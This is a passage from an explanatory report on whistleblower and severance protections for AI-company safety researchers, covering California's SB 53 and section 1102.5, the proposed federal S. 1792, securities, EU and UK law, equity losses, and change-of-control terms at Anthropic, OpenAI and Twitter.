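| Regulator | Strong protection for a confidential report to the right agency | Uncertain, apart from severe dangers covered by SB 53 |
| Journalist | Possible protection under California's rule on separation agreements, but none for trade secrets | Probably a breach, except for some remarks about working conditions |
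| Safety group | Similar to a journalist, but a confidential talk with its lawyer has more protection | Probably a breach unless the company has given permission |

### Why an unenforceable clause can still work

The Institute for Law & AI notes that a confidentiality agreement can be a powerful deterrent even when a court might refuse to enforce it. This is largely because it is expensive to find out whether a court would enforce it.

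Suppose the researcher talks to the journalist and the company sues. The researcher's own lawyers cost $150,000. If the researcher loses, they must also repay the $75,000 of severance and pay the company's $300,000 legal costs, for a total of $525,000. If the researcher has an 80% chance of winning and cannot recover their legal costs, the expected cost of the lawsuit is $225,000. Raising the chance of winning to 95% reduces it only to about $169,000, because the researcher must pay their own lawyers even if they win.

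If the winner can recover legal costs, the researcher's expected cost falls to $105,000 at an 80% chance of winning and to about $26,000 at 95%. When a contract makes an employee who loses pay the company's legal fees, California law generally makes the company pay the employee's fees if the employee wins. But the researcher may still have to find $150,000, twice the severance, before the case ends. Someone with vested shares they can't yet sell may not have that much cash.

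Companies seldom need to go that far. A letter from a lawyer costs very little and may be enough to silence someone who has never been in a lawsuit. If a dispute does go ahead and the former employee wins, private arbitration can keep the result secret, so that other former employees don't learn that the clause is void.

Research on non-competition terms provides some evidence that unenforceable clauses can still deter people. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, a 2020 paper by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, found that American workers who had signed such terms were less likely to move to competitors, even in states that don't enforce them. Workers' beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit helped to explain their choices. The study doesn't prove that the clauses caused the difference, because workers who had signed may have differed in other ways from those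 who hadn't. It also concerned changing jobs, and people may be even more cautious about speaking to a journalist, which doesn't come with a salary.

A company can correct people's beliefs about void terms easily, by writing to them. California gave employers until 14 February 2024 to write to staff whose contracts contained a void non-competition term, and the Board ordered Prime Communications to notify the former employees affected by its agreements. Such a letter works best if it names the clause and says the company won't enforce it. If employees are told only that an agreement applies "to the extent permitted by law", they have to work out what the law permits, and probably have to pay a lawyer to do so.

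## What can a dismissed safety researcher recover in law?

Defeating a silencing clause frees a dismissed researcher to talk, but it doesn't restore their job or unvested shares. To recover lost pay, the researcher generally has to show that the company dismissed them for making a report that the law protects. This is hardest for staff who warned of a danger that involved no breach of the law.

### California's general whistleblower law

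Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. They need only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and they can report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety researchers, who are paid to find problems. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

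The rules of proof favour the employee. A researcher has to show only that the report was probably one of the reasons for the dismissal. The company then has to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard. SB 497, a 2023 state law, also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, though the employer can rebut that presumption (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

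A researcher who wins can recover lost pay, damages for distress and legal fees. The state can also fine the employer up to $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls meagre. The damages are a bigger threat to an AI company, especially because the researcher can usually add a claim that the dismissal violated public policy. That claim lets a jury award punitive damages if the company acted maliciously.

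The section does not protect staff who report a danger when no law has been broken. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon if a user bypasses its safeguards, and the company lawfully releases it anyway. A tester who then warned the government would have no protection. The section also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models.

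### What SB 53 adds

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It makes some safety failures illegal, and it protects certain employees who report severe dangers even when no law has been broken.

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for the law, so it evidently expected to be covered.

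A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking any of these rules violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation.

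This could change the outcome for the researcher in the earlier example, who knew that the company had released a model against its evaluation team's advice. If the company was a large developer and its published framework said it wouldn't release a model without the team's approval, the release broke the law and the researcher could safely report it to the state.

SB 53's other protection is narrower. In the text passed by the California Legislature, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

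- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The definition would cover the tester who found the biological weapon problem if an attack could plausibly harm enough people. It wouldn't cover another example from the Institute for Law & AI, a model that helps terrorists use conventional explosives, however many people they might kill. It also wouldn't cover a risk of hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents.

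This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. It might also include information security staff, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. But a court could read the definition much more narrowly, so employees can't be sure they are covered before making a report.

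An earlier draft of California's AI safety law also protected contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final version leaves out many job roles and reduces the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. A developer may not make or enforce any contract that prevents such a report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, they must share reports with directors and officers, except for any director or officer accused in the report.

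An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. As LawAI points out, someone who reports an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

SB 53 has the same rules of proof as section 1102.5. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53 lacks a proper time limit for claims and a proper set of remedies. The objection is partly fair, but the law's remedies are in addition to those in other state laws, so a researcher can still seek damages.

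Its most useful remedy for someone with unvested shares may be a temporary court order. If there is reasonable cause to believe that a company retaliated against a covered employee, a judge can order the company to keep or reinstate them during the case, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Each extra month of employment is worth $108,333 in salary and vesting to the hypothetical researcher in the earlier examples. The company could still dismiss the researcher for unrelated misconduct.

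The state attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a reported danger that breaks no law, according to LawAI. A researcher could therefore risk their job to send a warning that the state does not act on.

### New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic also have staff in New York, where the general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, and harm to one person can be enough. It also covers many independent contractors. An employee can report to a manager or a public body, but normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

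New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. It probably needs one less than California's law did, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects people who report serious dangers and will also protect those who report breaches of the RAISE Act.

Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. This good-faith standard is easier to meet than California's requirement of reasonable cause. Few staff at the leading AI companies work in Illinois, but its law shows that a state can protect warnings about dangers that break no law without setting a threshold of 50 casualties.

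### The proposed federal law

No federal statute protects AI staff who warn of a danger that breaks no law. On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill to change this. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), who co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged staff from reporting to the government.

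U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any company, not just large AI developers. It would protect three kinds of report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI
- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

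Staff could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security, written before his dismissal in 2024, seems to fit the first category of disclosure. The last category would cover many dangers too small for SB 53. Gantt gives the example of a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes in some users.

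Gitau and colleagues want to delete the bill's words about failing to respond appropriately, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employer could point to even a superficial response and argue that the employee had nothing to report. The objection is sound, but they may overstate the danger, because the bill also protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes the response was inadequate.

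Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees who turn out to be wrong would need to have had a reasonable belief, which an honest but careless employee might not have. This is stricter than the standard Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says employees would only have to act in good faith.

An employee would first complain to the US Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The rules of proof would be much the same as in California. A successful employee's relief would include reinstatement, compensatory damages, legal costs, and double back pay (the pay lost between the dismissal and judgment or reinstatement) with interest.

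Under the bill, an employee can sue up to six years after the retaliation, or up to three years after learning the important facts. These limits could mislead people, because the employee must first file a complaint with the department. For that complaint, the bill uses the procedure of an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days to file. A careful researcher would assume that the 90-day limit applies.

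Under the bill, employees couldn't sign these rights away in an employment contract or a private arbitration agreement. In *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, Fisher Phillips tells employers that the bill would also override nondisclosure agreements. However, courts have usually let people settle an existing dispute, so a researcher who signs a release in return for severance may still lose the claim.

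The bill would do little for someone who hasn't yet decided whether to report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, want it to ban silencing agreements outright, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities reports. They also point out that it would not cover academics and other testers whom the company doesn't pay. The bill also has no visa provisions. Gitau and colleagues suggest giving foreign staff who suffer retaliation permission to work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. That permission could matter more than double pay several years later to someone who has 60 days to find a new sponsor.

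The bill, S. 1792, hasn't passed. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent in late September, and that it was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing negotiations over the defence bill on 1 December, but doesn't mention the whistleblower amendment.

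If Congress doesn't pass the terms before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. That probably won't hurt the bill's chances much, since both parties support it equally, but Grassley will have less control over the timetable.

A rival proposal could weaken existing protection. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It has its own whistleblower terms, but if it displaced SB 53's safety duties, a California employee could no longer report breaches of those duties as violations under section 1102.5.

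### What Anthropic's listing changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects whistleblowers at companies with registered shares. It began to cover Anthropic's staff when the company registered its shares for the November 2026 listing, and it will not cover OpenAI's staff until OpenAI lists. The act protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor.

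Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can move to federal court if the department takes too long. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but needn't prove that the employer meant to retaliate. A successful employee can get the job back and whatever else is needed to make them whole, though the act doesn't double back pay. Companies can't force these claims into arbitration under an agreement the employee signed beforehand.

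The Dodd-Frank Act doubles back pay and gives people up to six years to sue. It protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation, a limit the Supreme Court confirmed in 2018. A researcher who tells only their manager about a misleading safety statement can therefore claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but can't get double back pay.

The laboratory supplier Bio-Rad dismissed its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, after he internally reported suspected bribery in China. A jury awarded him nearly $3 million in lost pay, which the trial court doubled. In 2019 an appeals court removed the doubling because he hadn't gone to the SEC first, but it upheld the original amount and $5 million in punitive damages on his California public policy claim. A state claim can therefore be worth much more than a federal one.

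Under Dodd-Frank, someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive a reward of 10% to 30% of the money collected. The reward programme and the protection for SEC reports also apply to private companies, so they covered Anthropic's staff before the listing. But a listed company must make far more statements to investors, any of which could be false.

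Neither act helps an employee who thinks that a truthfully described model is too dangerous to release.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report, as well as colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for someone else's report. To be protected, the person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a dedicated reporting channel.

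The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, so the lack of protection for staff who report lawful dangers is less of a problem than it is in California.

The directive especially helps workers by shifting the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. Workers can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

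Under the EU's whistleblower directive, national law sets how much money a worker can recover. In Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal can reach five years' pay. The directive doesn't require countries to pay rewards. It also may not help a researcher in San Francisco much, since an American court would have to apply European employment protection to a dismissal in California.

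British law protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger needn't be illegal. Workers can tell their employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. The list includes no general AI regulator because Britain doesn't have one. The law also protects disclosures to the press, under stricter conditions. A contract can't prevent any of these protected disclosures.

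A whistleblowing dismissal can be harder to prove in Britain than in California, because British law requires the report to be the main reason for the dismissal. But compensation has no upper limit. An employee also has seven days from the dismissal to ask a tribunal to keep their pay going until the hearing. The tribunal agrees only if the claim looks likely to succeed.

In an ordinary unfair-dismissal case, the main award can't exceed a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. The £123,543 limit is about 8% of what OpenAI's British subsidiary spent on shares per employee in 2025. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to remove the cap on 1 January 2027 and cut the qualifying period from two years' service to six months.

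This change could help whistleblowers as much as any AI law. A London researcher who suspects retaliation but can't prove it will be able to claim their full loss by showing only that the dismissal was unfair, for instance because the company never told them what they were accused of.

### Three reports compared

The table applies these laws to three hypothetical reports. In each case, the researcher has good reason to believe the report, makes it to an official whom the law recognises, and works for an employer the law covers.

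| Law | The company told investors about a safety test that never happened | It skipped a test that its published safety framework requires | Its lawful release could help someone kill 20 people with conventional explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Protected | Protected, because SB 53 makes it illegal | Not protected |
| SB 53's own whistleblower terms | Only if the statement also breaks SB 53 | Protected for covered employees | Not protected |
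| New York's general law | Protected | Probably protected | Protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protected | Only if the company also misled investors | Not protected |
| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | Probably protected | Only if it leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| EU directive | Only if EU financial rules apply | Protected if the AI Act also requires the test | Only if the company breached the AI Act |
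| United Kingdom | Protected | Probably protected | Protected |

### Does lost equity count?

Suppose a company dismisses a researcher for making a protected report, and a court rules in the researcher's favor a year later. In that year, the researcher would have earned $300,000 in salary and another $1 million in equity would have vested. Suppose also that the researcher finds no other work and the share price doesn't change.

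| | Equity excluded | Equity counted |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay awarded once, as in California or under Sarbanes-Oxley | $300,000 | $1.3 million |
| Back pay doubled, as under Dodd-Frank or S. 1792 | $600,000 | $2.6 million |

If equity doesn't count, even double back pay would leave the researcher $700,000 worse off than if they had kept the job.

S. 1792 also allows a result between these two. A court could decide that unvested equity isn't back pay but still include it in compensatory damages. The researcher would then receive $600,000 for the salary and $1 million for the shares, or $1.6 million in total. Dodd-Frank doesn't provide for separate compensatory damages, so a court's definition of back pay matters more under that law.

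Gitau and colleagues call the case law on unvested equity thin and contested. Courts have allowed employees to recover stock options in some disputes but have treated the losses as speculative in others. In 2000, a federal appeals court let a former Safeway executive who was dismissed because of his age recover the gains he would have made on his options. In Shah v. Skillz (2024), a California appeals court held that stock options aren't wages under state law, though the employee could still claim damages for breach of contract.

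California's 2009 ruling in favour of Citigroup shouldn't settle the question either, because the employee in that case had resigned. A researcher dismissed for a protected report misses the vesting date only because the company broke the law, and it would be odd to let the company benefit from that. In 1998 a Scottish appeal court accepted a similar argument when it let unfairly dismissed bus company employees, who had to sell their shares, count the later rise in price as part of their loss.

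A court that counts equity still has to value it. If the shares in the example had tripled in price by the date of judgment, the lost $1 million could be worth $3 million, or much less if the court used the price on each vesting date. Anthropic's listing makes valuation easier because its shares now have a daily market price. OpenAI could still dispute the value of its shares.

Earnings from a new job reduce the award. If the researcher spent the year at a charity earning $150,000, the lost salary would fall by half. Double back pay would then be $300,000 without equity or $2.3 million with it. Equity makes up an even larger share of the loss for people who stay in safety work at lower pay.

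Uncertainty also lowers a claim's value in settlement talks. If the researcher has a 40% chance of winning under S. 1792, and a court is equally likely to exclude the equity or double it, the claim is worth $640,000 on average, about half the loss, before counting several years of stress and delay.

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by changing a few words in the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose defining back pay to include equity. Sayidali and colleagues propose naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. A good law would include both changes, because the first would help dismissed staff recover unvested shares and the second would protect shares they had already earned, like those at stake in Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI.

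### Would stronger laws invite leaks or weak claims?

The Institute for Law & AI raises two objections to protecting every disclosure by AI staff. A company could hire a rival's engineer and let them pass on the rival's secrets as whistleblowing. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it.

The American laws avoid most of this danger because they mainly protect reports to officials and managers. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law and directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. S. 1792 is looser, since an employee could send a report about a security weakness to any of more than 500 members of Congress, whose offices may not be ready to store it safely. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a formal reporting process, ideally run by an agency with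 experience handling sensitive AI information.

S. 1792 might also protect too little, because it covers only "lawful" acts, and the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If a researcher gave technical evidence to a government official about a danger that breaks no law, the employer could sue over trade secrets and argue that the bill doesn't apply. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious dangers.

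The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to protecting public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who goes public after official channels fail, if danger is imminent, or if the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. A worried researcher could easily believe that and go straight to a journalist. Even if they are wrong about the danger, nobody can make the information secret again. A safer law would protect the warning but leave the employee liable for publishing technical details that the public doesn't need.

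The other common objection is that people will abuse the protection. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could report a safety concern, then claim that the dismissal was retaliation. The 90-day presumption makes this more tempting, and doubling equity would too. The hypothetical employee who joined Anthropic in March 2025 was earning about $308,000 a month in equity at the listing price. Doubling a year of that equity would come to about $7.4 million, before any salary.

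Company records that predate the employee's report can defeat such a claim. The employee also needs a reasonable belief in what they reported, and Fisher Phillips advises employers that S. 1792 wouldn't protect reports made in bad faith. Under existing law, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, according to a complaint by two senators that Gitau and colleagues cite. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, so the dismissal rate doesn't show that most claims were weak. Congress later changed the law to cover subsidiaries.

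The studies of False Claims Act suits also suggest that larger rewards don't necessarily lower the average quality of claims. But even a weak retaliation claim costs money to defend against, and a manager may keep a poor employee too long to avoid one. S. 1792 would put that burden on small companies as well as AI developers worth a trillion dollars.

A reasonable compromise would be to double only the salary and pay for the lost equity once. The researcher in the example would receive $1.6 million, enough to cover the whole loss, and someone with a doubtful claim could no longer win twice the value of highly priced shares.

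## What happens to pay and severance when control of a company changes?

A court can take years to compensate a dismissed researcher for lost shares. Some contracts offer quicker protection by speeding up vesting, but only if control of the company changes, so that a new owner can't save money by dismissing people before they earn their equity. At Anthropic, only one executive is known to have such a term.

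### Single and double triggers

A single-trigger term vests an employee's unvested equity as soon as control of the company changes. A double-trigger term vests it only if the company also dismisses the employee without cause or the employee resigns for good reason. The dismissal or resignation usually has to happen within a fixed window, often from three months before the change of control to twelve months after it.

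Suppose a buyer takes over the hypothetical researcher's company at month 18, keeps the 48-month, $4 million grant in force, and dismisses the researcher without cause at month 24. The table assumes that the share price doesn't change.

| Term in the contract | Vested just after the takeover | Vested after the dismissal | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | $1.5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
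| Single trigger, all shares | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Double trigger, all shares | $1.5 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Double trigger, twelve months of shares | $1.5 million | $3 million | $1 million |

If the buyer waited until month 31, the double trigger's window would have closed, and the researcher would lose about $1.4 million.

A single trigger is best for employees, but buyers dislike it because staff who already own all their shares have less reason to stay. The buyer may have to pay them again to keep them, or offer less for the company. Most companies that offer acceleration choose a double trigger, which costs the buyer nothing unless it dismisses people or gives them good reason to leave. A double trigger protects a safety researcher less, because for a year after the takeover the new owner can still cancel the protection by finding cause for dismissal.

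Employees with neither term depend on the share plan. Many plans let the board decide whether the buyer takes over unvested awards, pays cash for them or cancels them.

### What counts as a change of control or a good reason?

Definitions of a change of control vary, but most include some of these events:

- Someone acquires more than half of the voting power.
- A merger leaves the existing shareholders with half or less of the combined company.
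- The company sells all or nearly all of its assets.
- Most of the board changes within a set period, unless the old directors approved the new ones.

Contracts usually exclude funding rounds and stock-market listings.

Good reason normally means a large cut in pay, duties or authority, a move to a distant workplace, or a serious breach of contract by the company. Many contracts copy their procedure from a US tax regulation on deferred pay. The employee gives notice within 90 days of the problem arising, the company gets at least 30 days to fix it, and the employee leaves within two years of when it arose. Someone who resigns as soon as the deal is announced, without following this procedure, will probably get nothing.

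These definitions protect a team's leader better than its members. If a new owner tells the head of model evaluations that the team can now only advise on releases, the head has lost authority and may have good reason to resign. A researcher on the team who still runs the same tests for the same salary probably doesn't have good reason, even if nobody has to act on the results any more.

### Why executives have these terms and researchers often don't

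Before it listed, the software company Twilio gave the usual justification for protecting executives in a takeover. Its *Executive Severance Plan* (2016) describes keeping key managers as essential to shareholders' interests, and states that the possibility of dismissal around a takeover creates uncertainty among them. Executives also help decide whether to sell the company, and a chief executive who would lose a job and $20 million of unvested shares might oppose an offer that is good for everyone else.

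Shareholders have less reason to protect researchers than executives, because researchers don't negotiate the sale. Researchers also seldom bring a lawyer to their salary negotiations. But protection can still help a company keep them. If safety staff expect a buyer to cut their team, they may start leaving at the first rumours, while the company still needs them to test its models. Protecting 100 researchers with $2.5 million unvested each would cost a buyer at most $250 million, or 0.025% of the price of a trillion-dollar company. The buyer would pay that much only if it dismissed all of them.

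Some researchers may have such terms without outsiders knowing. US rules require listed companies to describe severance terms for their executive officers, as Cooley's *Executive Compensation* explains, but not for ordinary staff.

Anthropic's filing shows how much an executive can get. Before 2026, only chief financial officer Krishna Rao had severance protection, according to Financial Express. In October 2026, he, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei signed new agreements. The first three rows of the table apply if the company dismisses them without cause or they resign for good reason, whether or not control changes.

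| | Each of the Amodeis | Rao |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 24 months, or $2.76 million | 12 months, or $1.25 million |
| Health cover | 12 months | 12 months |
| Extra vesting of time-based equity | 12 months | 12 months |
| Extra protection around a change of control | None | All unvested equity can vest |

Rao's last term is mainly a double trigger, because he must also lose his job around the time of the deal. His equity can also vest in full if the deal would cancel it without compensation. The filing valued this protection at $134 million at the end of 2025, when the shares were worth $17.66. That matches the total paper gain on his 8.17 million unvested options from 2024, at $16.36 each. On the same vesting schedule, about 4.96 million of those options would still have been unvested at the November 2026 listing, with a paper gain of about $405 million at $83 a share.

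The extra vesting is worth far more than the salary. Twelve months of vesting on Rao's 2024 options covers 3.5 million options, with a paper gain of about $286 million at the listing price. Anthropic presents equity that vests over time as a way to keep its leaders, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026), but the severance agreements also reduce how much money those leaders lose if they are dismissed.

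Under Rao's ordinary severance terms, the hypothetical researcher would receive $300,000 in salary and $1 million in shares if dismissed at month 18. The total is more than 17 times the $75,000 offer in the earlier examples. Published accounts of the filing don't describe any such agreement for Anthropic's researchers.

### The tax on takeover payments

Two sections of the US tax code, 280G and 4999, discourage very large payments tied to a change of control. They apply when the payments reach three times the recipient's average annual taxable pay from the company over the previous five years, or over a shorter period for someone who joined later. The recipient then owes a 20% tax on everything above that average, in addition to income tax, and the company can't deduct the excess from its taxable profits.

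The threshold creates a sudden jump. The figures below are for someone with average pay of $1 million, before income tax.

| Takeover payments | 20% tax | Left after this tax |
|---|---|---|
| $2.9 million | $0 | $2.9 million |
| $3 million | $400,000 | $2.6 million |
| $3.2 million | $440,000 | $2.76 million |
| $3.5 million | $500,000 | $3 million |

Someone due $3.2 million would keep more after tax if they received slightly less than $3 million, and many contracts automatically reduce the payments in such cases. Alternatively, the company can pay the tax for the executive, which is called a gross-up. Anthropic doesn't offer gross-ups.

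The tax applies to officers (at most 50 people), people who own more than 1% of the company's shares, and the highest-paid 1% of staff, up to 250 people. At Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, the last group would contain 53 people. A very well-paid researcher could be among them, but most safety staff wouldn't be.

Even a researcher in that group might not owe anything. When a takeover speeds up the vesting of shares that would have vested with time anyway, the tax rules usually count only 1% of their value for each month of acceleration, plus an allowance for interest. If a single trigger vested the hypothetical researcher's remaining $2.5 million at month 18, a little over $500,000 would count. With average pay of $300,000, the threshold for the tax would be $900,000, so adding $75,000 of severance wouldn't reach it. Grants made in the year before the takeover normally count in full,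 which could change the result for a recent hire. Still, the tax is a poor reason not to protect ordinary researchers.

The tax doesn't apply to a private company's payments if shareholders with more than 75% of the voting power, excluding shares held by the recipients, approve them after full disclosure. The vote must decide whether the executive gets the money, so the executive must first agree to give up the excess if shareholders reject it. OpenAI can use this exemption until it lists its shares on a stock exchange.

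Anthropic lost it when its shares began trading. If a buyer had taken over the company with its shares at $83 and dismissed Rao just afterwards, at least $36 million of the acceleration on his 2024 options would have counted. He would have owed roughly $7 million in extra tax, a small part of his gain.

### Would a power shift inside Anthropic trigger anyone's protection?

Two bodies share control of Anthropic, and power could move between them without anyone buying the company. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

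The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's shares, as Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains. The share, which has no expiry date, was not in the first draft of the filing.

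Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Employees vote through Class E stock. Staff who join a competitor lose their shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, but they lose only their votes because the stock has no economic value.

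The table applies the usual definitions of a change of control to four such shifts. Rao's own contract may define the term differently.

| Shift | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| The founders receive 50.1% of the votes just before the listing | Yes, read literally, unless the contract excludes it |
| Enough founders leave for the trust to become dominant | Probably not, because nobody acquires most of the votes |
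| The trust replaces most of the directors against the board's wishes | Possibly, if the definition covers changes to the board |
| The founders and employees overrule the trust | Probably not, unless most of the board changes as a result |

The first row is mostly a technicality. Lawyers normally exclude a company's own reorganisation, and Rao kept his job anyway.

Even if one of these shifts counted as a change of control, only Rao is known to have a contract term that such a change would trigger. Yet within days, a new board majority could replace the chief executive and rewrite the company's rules for releasing models. That would matter more to a safety researcher than to a chief financial officer, but the researcher would keep the same job, salary and vesting schedule, so it would not trigger any rights under an ordinary contract.

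A hostile takeover is a much smaller worry, because a buyer could acquire every ordinary share on the market and still have less than half of the votes, and the founders could block a merger that needed shareholders' approval. At Anthropic, protection against a new owner is therefore less useful than protection against a change of policy under the current owners.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The dismissal put in doubt a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, in which staff were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

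Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had offered them jobs and said it would match their pay. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and the share sale later went ahead.

Neither kind of trigger would have helped the staff. Nobody bought OpenAI, and the company hadn't dismissed them. Only one of the four directors who removed Altman stayed on the new three-person board, but most definitions of a change of control exempt board changes that the outgoing directors agree to. Acceleration also only makes equity vest sooner. If OpenAI had collapsed, even twice as many vested units would have been worth very little.

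A credible offer from another employer to hire almost all the staff at once protected them more effectively. It also made the letter hard to interpret. Some signatories presumably thought the board had behaved badly, and some wanted to save the share sale. A safety researcher who agreed with the board had to choose between supporting it and protecting what may have been most of their wealth.

### Twitter in 2022

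Elon Musk took control of Twitter on 27 October 2022, when he completed his $44 billion purchase of the company. He immediately dismissed four senior executives, including the chief executive, Parag Agrawal. By their account, the company's severance plan entitled each of them to a year's salary and the vesting of their remaining shares at the takeover price of $54.20.

Musk's side paid them nothing, saying it had dismissed them for cause and alleging gross negligence and wilful misconduct. They denied the allegations and sued in March 2024 for about $128 million. The case settled in October 2025, nearly three years after the dismissals, on terms that aren't public.

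About half of Twitter's roughly 7,500 employees lost their jobs a week after the purchase. The deal had converted their unvested shares into a right to $54.20 each in cash, payable on the original vesting dates, so employees without accelerated vesting lost any payments due after they left. In a class action for about 6,000 former staff, the plaintiffs claimed at least $500 million in severance, or about $83,000 each on average. They alleged that an existing plan had promised most staff two months' pay plus a week's pay for each year of service, and senior staff six months, but that the company had offered one month at most.

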